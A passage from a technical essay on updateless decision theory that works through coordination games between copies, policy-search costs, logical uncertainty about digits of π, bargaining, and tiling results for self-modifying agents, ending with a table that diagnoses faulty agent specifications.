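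McAllister replied with three conditions that don't mention the right answer. M must be certain which history follows from each output. The agent must get the utility M leads it to expect. And if someone tampered with one copy's output, the resulting history must be the one M gives for that output. There are 16 ways to fill in the table with certainties, since each row allows two histories. McAllister went through them and found that only two meet all three conditions. These are the table above and its mirror image, which leads to BA, and both succeed.

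These conditions make each copy treat the other's output as fixed and choose the best response to it. The remaining tables therefore correspond to the game's Nash equilibria. Every equilibrium without randomization is a success in this game, but in a game with a good equilibrium and a poor one, an M that led to the poor one could meet the same conditions. McAllister expected that his third condition might rule out every successful agent in some other game.

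Nesov's deeper objection was that M is supposed to be a general algorithm for judging any world program, so nobody can choose its values for a particular game. The problem doesn't indicate whether the other copy will return A or B, so a sound M should give both outputs substantial probability. He did allow that M might make one output slightly more probable, perhaps by enough to settle the choice. Suppose M gives copy 1 a probability of 0.51 that copy 2 returns B, and gives copy 2 a probability of 0.51 that copy 1 returns A. Copy 1 then scores A at 10.2 and B at 9.8, copy 2 has the opposite scores, and they succeed. But if M gives each copy a probability above 0.5 that the other returns A, both return B and fail.

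So McAllister was right that some UDT1 agents succeed. But to build one, the designer needs an M that already favors a particular pair of outputs, whereas UDT1.1 selects a pair using the payoffs and a tie-breaking rule.

### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing among equilibria

When agents share a utility function, their best policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by changing its own part of the policy, they would all gain, so the policy would not have been the best. This suggests that the purpose of UDT1.1 is to pick the best equilibrium. Slepnev disagreed and offered two games to distinguish that purpose from equilibrium selection.

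In the first game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1 and $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. The game has two equilibria, but a UDT1 agent that searches for proofs can still get the $200. Alice and Bob run the same program on the same input, so the agent can prove that if every instance presses button 2, each wins $200.

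In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, and Slepnev argued that UDT1 cannot reach it. A UDT1 player told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what happens if everyone with that instruction presses button 1, but the payoff also depends on what a player does when told to press button 2. UDT1.1 evaluates the policy "press whichever button they name" and can prove that it pays $500. On this view, UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but does not choose among them.

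Another commenter objected that obeying looks better unless one thinks that obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. Obeying is at least as good even in that case. Let p be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and q the probability that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Obeying is worth 500p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 400p, which is at least 100, and disobeying is worth 100q, which is at most 100. So no possible M makes disobeying better, and the two tie only if p is 0 and q is 1. UDT1 therefore fails the second game only if it requires a proof of an exact payoff. Slepnev accepted that the difference between the two theories may blur when M supplies probabilities, and said that nobody could know until someone formalized M.

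Choosing a whole policy can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose we tell the players in the first game their names, so that they receive different inputs. If M gives Alice a probability above 2/3 that Bob presses button 1, she presses button 1. If M also gives Bob a probability above 2/3 that Alice presses button 1, he does the same, and each gets $100. UDT1.1 compares all four policies, which pay $100, $200, $0 and $0, and chooses the one that pays $200.

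### Recovering Bayesian predictions from a policy

An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance can still learn from what it sees, because the policy may prescribe different outputs for different inputs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a numerical example with an urn of five red and five white balls. The input to S is the list of colors drawn so far, and the score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the color drawn.

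Suppose S always returns the fraction of remaining balls that are red. The score is a sum of logarithms, so it equals the logarithm of the product of ten fractions. Their denominators are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which multiply to 3,628,800. The numerators are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the red balls and the same for the white balls, which multiply to 120 × 120 = 14,400. The order of the draws changes only the order of these numbers, so the product is always 14,400/3,628,800 = 1/252 and the score is always log2(1/252), or about −7.98.

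In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. After the seventh draw, S's score is −7.98. Only white balls remain, so S gives red a probability of 0 and loses nothing on the last three draws. A policy that always returns 1/2 loses 1 on every draw and finishes at −10.

No policy has a better average than −7.98. There are 252 possible sequences of colors, all equally likely. Multiplying a policy's predictions along a sequence gives the probability it assigns to that sequence, and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The average score is highest when the 252 probabilities are equal, because raising a probability adds less to its logarithm than lowering it by the same amount subtracts. For example, raising one sequence's probability from 1/252 to 1.5/252 adds about 0.58, while lowering another's to 0.5/252 subtracts 1. The policy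 that always returns 1/2 gives each sequence a probability of only 1/1,024, because it puts about three quarters of its probability on sequences that can't occur, such as ten reds in a row.

Bayesian updating gives the same predictions, because the score is a sum in which each term depends on one entry of the policy. The entry for "one red ball so far" affects the score only in orders that begin with red. The next ball is red in 4/9 of these, so the best entry is 4/9 whatever the other entries are. UDT1 could therefore choose each prediction separately and reach the same policy. But in the problem of the two copies, the payoff depends on both entries together.

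Dai suggested that S could find the best predictions either by deducing them or by generating many random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score. The second method searches over whole policies, although the formal design in the same post chooses one output at a time.

### The cost of searching through policies

With n inputs and m outputs, there are m^n policies, because each input can be mapped to any of the m outputs. The two copies have 2² = 4 policies to consider, but an agent with a 10-bit input and a yes-or-no output has 2^1,024, a 309-digit number. UDT1 compares only m outputs when an input arrives.

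Even the urn example has too many policies to search exhaustively. S can receive 671 different lists of colors before a draw. If it can return only the 11 values 0, 0.1, ..., 1, there are 11^671 policies, a number with 699 digits. Choosing each prediction separately requires only 671 × 11 = 7,381 comparisons.

For an agent that makes a series of observations, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. No search method avoids this problem in general, because for any policy we could construct an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows that policy in every possible situation. An agent that knew nothing about such an environment would have to try the policies one by one. Faster methods therefore have to assume something about the environments the agent will face.

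### Choosing locally with some knowledge of the rest

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) returns to choosing one action at a time and asks what assumptions would make this work. Diffractor announced a series of ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the series index still listed only five in December 2025.

Diffractor treats the versions of an agent that receive different inputs as players in a game with a shared utility function. If that utility is a sum with one term for each player, as in the urn example, each player can choose alone. A weaker assumption is that changing the agent's behavior at one input shifts the probabilities of later observations by the same amount whatever the agent does at other inputs. Under this assumption, far fewer numbers are needed to describe an environment. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the count falls from a number with over 300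 digits to a few million.

Even under this assumption, expected utility may not split into separate terms. In Diffractor's example, an agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and fighting a monster, which is worth 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. The agent loses if the monster is prepared, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the agent's probability of fighting, p. The expected utility is 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p². Its maximum is 0.5625, at p = 1/4, compared with 0 for always fighting and 0.5 for never fighting.

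Diffractor proposes that the agent estimate its own policy and ask whether taking an action slightly more often would help. Here, fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if p is above 1/4. The agent therefore fights whenever it believes p is below 1/4 and otherwise takes the safe reward. If its beliefs come from a logical inductor that predicts its behavior well, they should settle near 1/4, and the agent should fight about a quarter of the time.

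The same procedure has mixed results in the earlier games. In the problem of the two copies, suppose both copies believe that each returns A with probability 1/2. A small change in either probability makes no difference, so they stay at $5 each. If copy 2's probability of returning A is 0.45 instead, copy 1 gains by returning A more often, copy 2 then gains by returning B more often, and they reach $10 each. In the button game with names, suppose each player believes that the other presses button 2 with probability 0.2. Small improvements then lead both players to button 1 and $100 each, although $200 was available. Diffractor expects such dead ends to be less of a problem when there are a great many inputs, because there are more directions in which to improve. Diffractor bases this hope on experience with similar methods elsewhere, and the published posts don't prove it.

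The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, lists four terms that an agent adds up when making a local choice. The first three are its action's effects on the future, on earlier predictions of the action, and on branches where events went differently. The fourth corrects for cases where an earlier self expects the later one to overlook the special power of an early commitment. In counterfactual mugging, the lost $100 is an effect on the future, which the agent evaluates with its present beliefs. The $10,000 is an effect on another branch, which the agent evaluates with the beliefs of its most recent self that did not yet know how the coin would land. An agent can therefore abandon a plan if the present stakes turn out to be far larger than its earlier self imagined.

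The post also uses a shortcut from Kosoy's work on updating. After an observation, the agent tracks the probability of reaching its present situation and the expected utility if it had never reached it. If the agent can estimate how its action affects these two quantities, it doesn't need a detailed account of what it would do in every other situation. In the ten-step example, this reduces the description from about two million numbers to about two thousand, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could reduce the growth further, but Diffractor knows no principled way to group them.

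### Agents with different code or preferences

Dai called his fix straightforward for agents that share both their source code and their preferences. The problem is harder for agents that share only their preferences, because they may break ties differently. For example, if one agent lists f3 first and another lists f4 first, both can return A.

Slepnev later argued that agents with the same utility function can coordinate without identical code. Each follows the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility, and none gains by deviating. An agent can reason this way without proving theorems about other minds. A commenter replied that the argument justifies assuming the others will follow the same plan, but still needs that assumption. If the others have already settled on a different plan, an agent may do best by joining them. Slepnev accepted the correction and said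 he remained very unsure about the idea.

Different preferences are a more serious problem. Dai gave an example of two agents that are identical except for what they want. Each chooses C or D, without randomizing, and the first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff:

| | Second agent: C | Second agent: D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent: D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each agent applies UDT1.1 to its own preferences, as if it could set both outputs. Each agent's best pair is D for itself and C for the other, so both return D and get nothing. They would do better if they agreed to maximize the sum of their payoffs, which is 9 in either successful outcome, and to break the tie by a shared rule. But the agent that gets 4 under that rule would have preferred a different one, and UDT1.1 doesn't determine which rule they should adopt.

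Dai had hoped that agents pursuing their own preferences could reach a good and fair outcome by considering logical correlations. He became pessimistic because, if such reasoning can fail for two copies that want the same thing, it may not be enough for agents that want different things. He suggested working from the top down instead, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences and finding out how to get agents to join the arrangement. Nesov was more hopeful. He pointed out that one can pose the coordination problem for two agents with nothing in common, and he expected it to have a solution that doesn't depend on a shared plan made in advance, though he couldn't give one.

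Slepnev thought decision theory could cover one further class of games, in which some group of players can jointly guarantee each member's highest possible payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is outside this class because each player gets the highest payoff by defecting while the other cooperates. Another participant in the discussion proposed giving all the agents an oracle that predicts their actions and steers them to one of the better equilibria. This would extend policy choice to agents with different utility functions, but in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Slepnev expected research on the remaining games to produce many competing solutions and no single best one.

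## Deciding how much to compute before fixing the policy

UDT1.1 ranks policies by the probabilities in M, and M changes as the agent calculates. Dai's specification keeps the world weights fixed whatever input arrives, but it has no such rule for M. Suppose the agent computes a distant digit of π and finds it is even. If it assigns probability zero to every history in which the digit is odd and then picks a policy, it has updated on a mathematical fact much as a Bayesian updates on a coin toss.

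Computing before fixing the policy usually does no harm, and an agent that refused to learn mathematics could hardly plan at all. Computing first causes trouble when the payoff depends on what the agent would have done if the calculation had come out differently, or on what someone else could work out about the agent in advance.

### An agent that can compute the forecast

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can compute more than the agent can. Gary Drescher described a version in which the agent can compute more. The agent runs the predictor before choosing. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it relies on general reasoning about how such agents decide.

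Once the agent has the forecast, it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can follow this argument without running anyone's code, so it forecasts two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent picks its policy before it computes the forecast. Let p be the probability of a one-boxing forecast if its policy is to one-box whatever it later computes, and q the probability of that forecast if its policy is to two-box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000q, so one-boxing is better if p − q is more than 0.001. After the computation, p and q are equal and two-boxing is better by $1,000. The agent could run the predictor without losing money if it ignored the result, but it loses the million by adding the forecast to M before choosing.

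*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns the problem into two proof searches and finds that computing power is only part of the explanation. One side searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent goes through the payoffs from $1,001,000 down and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do.

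| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a length limit | Peano arithmetic, no limit | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to a length limit | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent's search must end, so a proof in Peano arithmetic can follow the search step by step and establish its result. The agent can prove in ZFC that the predictor will make no mistake. It therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

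In the second row, the predictor's search must end, so the agent can trace it and prove what the box contains. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes both either way. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter pointed out that the losing agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield nothing and finds no proof that it would yield $1,000,000.

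The same weakness appears in bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars only if the numbers sum to 10 or less. A human who knows only that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The updateless agent predicts this and writes 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. The human gets $9 because they cannot predict the agent.

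### A digit of π in place of the coin

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100.

| | Pay if asked | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows the digit | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | $0 |
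| After it has calculated that the digit is even | −$100 | $0 |

The figures are the same as in the original problem, but the probabilities come from a different part of the specification. When Omega tosses a coin, U contains two world programs with equal weight. When Omega uses a digit instead, there is one constant program with one possible result, and the even chance comes from M. An agent that keeps U fixed and recalculates M will therefore pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent has computed.

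Slepnev argues for paying by imagining an AI that has to write its own successor. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the AI receives the winnings. The AI has to decide only whether the successor pays when asked, which is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each case a probability of 1/2 takes the bet, so it writes a successor that pays. If the AI itself would refuse to pay after calculating the digit, it would want its successor to decide differently than it does.

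In the discussion of *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty*, Nesov objected that the successor could follow a conditional rule, such as calculating the digit first and acting on the answer. Tyrrell McAllister replied that this adds nothing, because Omega asks only when the digit is even. Nesov accepted this but concluded that the successor should refuse. An agent that sees how a coin fell learns which of several worlds it is in, and the other worlds still count. If it calculates a digit, it learns that one of the supposed worlds does not exist, and Nesov gave that world no value.

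This is a serious difficulty for anyone who interprets the world weights as degrees of caring. An agent can care about what happens in a universe where a coin fell differently, but it is less clear what it could care about in a universe where 2 + 2 = 5. One of Slepnev's readers called the idea a type error, since mathematical statements describe structures and an agent should care about the structures.

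Another reader doubted that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after verifying that it is even, which no correct verification could show. Slepnev welcomed a suggestion to compare proof lengths. Omega would conclude that the agent pays if "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses". One objection was that some digits might have very short proofs of their own, and then the agent would lose money for a reason it could not control. One reply was that the problem only makes sense for facts that are harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. An agent offered the same deal on "1 = 1" would know the answer before it could commit to anything.

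How Omega picked the digit also matters. If it chose a position at random, about half of the agents would find an odd digit, and agents that always pay would average $4,950. If it searched for an even digit in order to collect $100, the chance of winning was never 50%. Slepnev used the random case as a further argument for paying. Nesov replied that an agent who pays for this reason is cooperating with players of other games, about other digits, and that the problem statement should then include those games. They agreed on that point, but it leaves open what to do about one digit in isolation. If Omega asks about the same even digit every week, for example, an agent that keeps paying loses $5,200 a year, and there is no consistent world in which it wins.

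### Handing a universe to another agent

Dai's bargaining problem of 2012 raises the stakes. You are an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of π, and you have checked the result, which is odd. Omega tells you how it used the digit:

| Digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
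| Even | An agent that wants staples | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The staples agent now asks you for the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever got control would give it to the other. With each digit equally likely, that agreement gives you an expected 0.5 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips. If both agents keep whatever they get, you expect 0.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 paperclips, ten billion times fewer.

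The argument for refusing is that you know the digit, so keeping control yields 10^10 paperclips and giving it up yields none. The staples agent has nothing to offer in return, and there is no universe with an even digit in which it could have kept its side of the agreement. Anyone who favors the agreement must also believe that the staples agent would have honored it, and one commenter argued that there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.

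Nesov first said that you should keep everything. Dai then asked him to suppose that, before you can calculate the digit, Omega offers to replace you with an agent that will hand over control. Refusing means giving up an even chance of 10^20 paperclips for an even chance of 10^10, but accepting means wanting your successor to do what you would not do yourself.

Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he no longer knew how to make such decisions. He was troubled that learning the digit makes both agents' prospects worse, whatever the digit is, because the agent in control has no reason to give anything away and the other has nothing to bargain with. Dai said he was in a similar position.

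Dai also gave a practical version, in which two people are building an AI together and must decide on its goals. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, but they don't yet know how powerful the AI will be or how many resources it will need to satisfy each of them, so the weights will probably look wrong later. They could instead enter both sets of goals separately and let the AI apply a bargaining rule once it knows more, but by then one of them may have nothing to bargain with. They could also bargain as if they knew even less than they do now. A commenter applied the problem to a single person with conflicting values, who might do well to leave the conflict unresolved until they know more of the relevant facts.

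### Where to stop calculating

In all three problems, an agent does better by fixing its policy early. But its early beliefs about mathematics are poor, and if it chooses a policy based on them, it will make mistakes that a little more calculation would have prevented. Dai asked how far back the agent should go, and whether it should also honor deals it would have made before knowing the first digit of π, or that 1 + 1 = 2. A self that is early enough would know too little arithmetic to see that the deal was good.

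One proposal is to stop computing at what the programmers know. If they know the first digit of π but not the millionth, the AI may treat the first as certain and the millionth as uncertain forever. This cut-off is definite but arbitrary. If one builder fixed an agent's policy before calculating the digit in Dai's problem and another did so afterwards, the first agent would hand over control and the second would not, so the first would give up control without ever being able to receive it.

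Nesov suggested early in the same discussion that coordinating agents discard only the knowledge they do not share. In the original mugging, that knowledge is one bit, the result of the coin toss. In the bargaining problem, both agents can know the digit, so they keep that knowledge and the agent in control gives up nothing. This approach avoids relying on primitive beliefs, but the agents fail to reach the bargain.

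Slepnev described a more flexible design in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports work done mostly with Paul Christiano in September 2013. The agent keeps a "logical prior", its creators' probabilities for facts they could not calculate, but it chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly. Dai had proposed this change under the name UDT2. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $10 if the digit is odd and loses $6 if it is even. With the probabilities fixed at 1/2, the agent compares these programs:

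| Program | Value in the bet | Value in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without calculating | $2 | $4,950 |
| Refuse without calculating | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate the digit, then accept or pay only if it is odd | $5 | $0 |

The agent has the same prior in both problems, but it calculates the digit for the bet and pays without calculating it in the mugging. The third program is worth nothing in the mugging because Omega never asks for payment when the digit is odd.

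Slepnev derived the probabilities from a weighted set of theories, such as arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of these is inconsistent, but the agent's creators cannot tell which. The agent samples random valid proofs from the theories, with probabilities that depend on proof length. Among the sampled proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs program B, the payoff is N", the share with a particular N is the probability of that payoff. Two earlier attempts had failed, one because a theory with no short contradiction might gain one whether the next axiom was a given statement or its negation. The successful version still needs someone to choose suitable theories and weights.

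*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) suggests that the agent should act as if it had updated whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Its example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses and then makes the real one. On heads, Omega asks for $10, and on tails it may pay $100.

In one version, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 after seeing the practice tosses it actually saw. Giving up the $10 is then worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12, so the agent refuses. In the other version, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving up the $10, counting every series of practice tosses it might have seen. Agreeing after ten heads then also raises the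 agent's expected winnings in worlds where the practice tosses came out differently. Agreeing after any given series adds 0.5 × $100 = $50 times the probability of that series, and costs at most $10 times the same probability, so the agent gives up the $10 whatever tosses it has seen.

The agent has the same prior in both versions, and it uses the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning about the agent does. If digits of π worked the same way, an agent could calculate freely and ignore the result only where someone else's decision depended on what the agent would do without that result. But Demski and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to do this for calculation, partly because nobody has settled what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

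### Situations the earlier self cannot describe

*Embedded Agency* objects that an earlier self cannot foresee every situation. Calculation also strengthens this objection, because the later self knows things that the earlier one could not have stated.

A thinking agent's policy has to map complete belief states to actions. Demski and colleagues consider an agent whose beliefs are the prices of a logical inductor, a market in mathematical sentences. On any day, the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced, so the agent has no considered probability that it will later be in a particular belief state.

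Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to fill this gap. If a sentence's price on tomorrow's list is 0.8, its probability today, conditional on that list, must also be 0.8. Today's price must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, so a price of 0.5 today is consistent with equal chances of 0.8 and 0.2 tomorrow. A day of thinking then counts as a Bayesian update on the new list. Demski and colleagues consider the construction incomplete because it allows an inductor to assign probability 1 to its prices never changing.

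The inductor's early prices are also almost arbitrary, because it has had no time to correct them. An updateless agent that defers to them may honor commitments that made no sense.

### When an agent would keep its own decision procedure

Slepnev's successor argument applies the general test of whether an agent would choose to replace its own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They prove several tiling results for updateless agents and present them as mathematical sketches.

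For UDT1.1 they need only one assumption, which they call policy fairness. If two policies lead to the same outward behavior, they have the same expected utility. It would be unfair, for example, to penalize an agent for being written in one programming language and not another. Any policy that includes modifying oneself has a counterpart that behaves the same way without modification. By fairness the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. (It may be indifferent.)

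Drescher's predictor could violate this assumption. A predictor with little computing power might recognize that a simple program takes one box, but fail to recognize that a long program takes one box after first running the predictor.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles every choice in one calculation, leaving the agent no later choices to trust. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, the requirement that an agent be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

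UDT1 is more promising because it chooses one output at a time. The first theorem about it needs an extra assumption: whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's outputs also looks at least as good when judged alone. This excludes problems like the button game, in which two players can both settle on the worse button. But it comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good, which the theorem should explain.

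Another theorem replaces these assumptions with five narrower ones:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other input, and cannot force another modification.
- Modifying that response has the same value as pretending to modify it when the response was already the new one.
- The agent expects its own method of choosing the response to do at least as well as any specific response it could name.
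- The agent is certain that the best response judged alone is also the best when combined with its best choice now.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT1's rule later, though it need not know which output the rule will select.

The proof compares a modification with leaving the later choice alone. The second assumption implies that the modification is worth no more than the best combination of a present act and a later response. The third, fourth and fifth imply that the agent expects at least that much if it acts now without modifying anything and lets its later self choose. It therefore has no reason to dictate the later response. A variant in the appendix uses somewhat different versions of the third and fourth assumptions.

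Demski and colleagues say the limits on self-modification are obviously severe. They also criticize the third assumption, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that can do this has nearly predicted its later self.

The theorems also assume that the agent uses a single prior for every decision, so they do not cover an agent whose probabilities for digits of π change as it thinks. In Slepnev's example, such an agent wants to bind its successor. Demski and Martín Soto tried earlier to define an updateless agent with logical induction, but their attempt produced no theorem of this kind, and Demski and colleagues describe the resulting version as not very good.

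### Dai's later doubts and the replies

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was "really not sure" whether the theory was even on the right track. He thought the theory's main result might be that it had exposed problems few people had considered, where before there had been only the old dispute about Newcomb's problem. In a comment he recalled that the theory had once looked like a clear advance because it solved several puzzles at once, before anyone knew how long the remaining problems would stay open.

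His list includes preferences about oneself, the source of the preferences that replace probabilities in puzzles about copies, the success of a few defectors among many cooperators, and the definition of what follows from an output. He added that people do not have their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about logical correlations. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to how philosophical problems get solved.

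The commitment race is the item closest to the present problem. An agent that commits first can force others to adapt, as the human who writes 9 does. If thinking less counts as committing earlier, each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much, but two agents that both write 9 get nothing. The obvious remedy is to be updateless about mathematics as well, but Dai wrote that it was not clear how to make this work.

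Soto replied that he and Demski had been trying to formalize that remedy and had run into some of the same problems. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto concluded that a fully satisfactory version probably doesn't exist, and that even very capable agents would not automatically adopt one or bargain much better if they did. In the comments, he agreed with a defender of choosing by the original prior that this is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value by that prior. But he thought such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. They can get trapped by a bad prior, such as one that makes further thought look harmful, and they can fail to coordinate because each holds to a different early commitment.

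The dispute about impossible worlds has also continued. A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft by Soto on the apparent impossibility of treating disproved mathematical possibilities as real worlds. Dai replied to the post that his first post on the theory had stated its metaphysical assumptions explicitly. Those assumptions cover every mathematical structure that exists, which excludes any structure in which an odd digit of π is even.

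### Diagnosing a specification

A designer can run a proposed agent through the standard test problems and use its mistakes to find the faulty part.

| Symptom | Part at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay after the coin lands heads | World weights that change with the input | Keep the original weights for every input |
| Takes both boxes when the predictor runs a disguised copy | M, which misses the logical dependence | Proofs or conditional probabilities that connect the two programs |
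| Takes $5 when $10 is available | M, which accepts a misleading proof | The chicken rule, where its conditions hold |
| Both numbered copies return A | A rule that chooses one output at a time | Choose a whole policy, with a shared way to break ties |
| Computes the forecast, takes both boxes and gets $1,000 | M, which includes the forecast before the agent chooses | Choose the policy before using the forecast |
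| Would write a successor that pays for a digit of π, but refuses to pay itself | M, recalculated between the two decisions | A logical prior fixed at the programmers' state of knowledge |
| Bets on a digit without calculating it, although it easily could | A set of outputs that contains only actions | Let the agent choose which program to run next |
| Both players demand $9 and get nothing | A policy fixed before either has considered the other | No general remedy so far |
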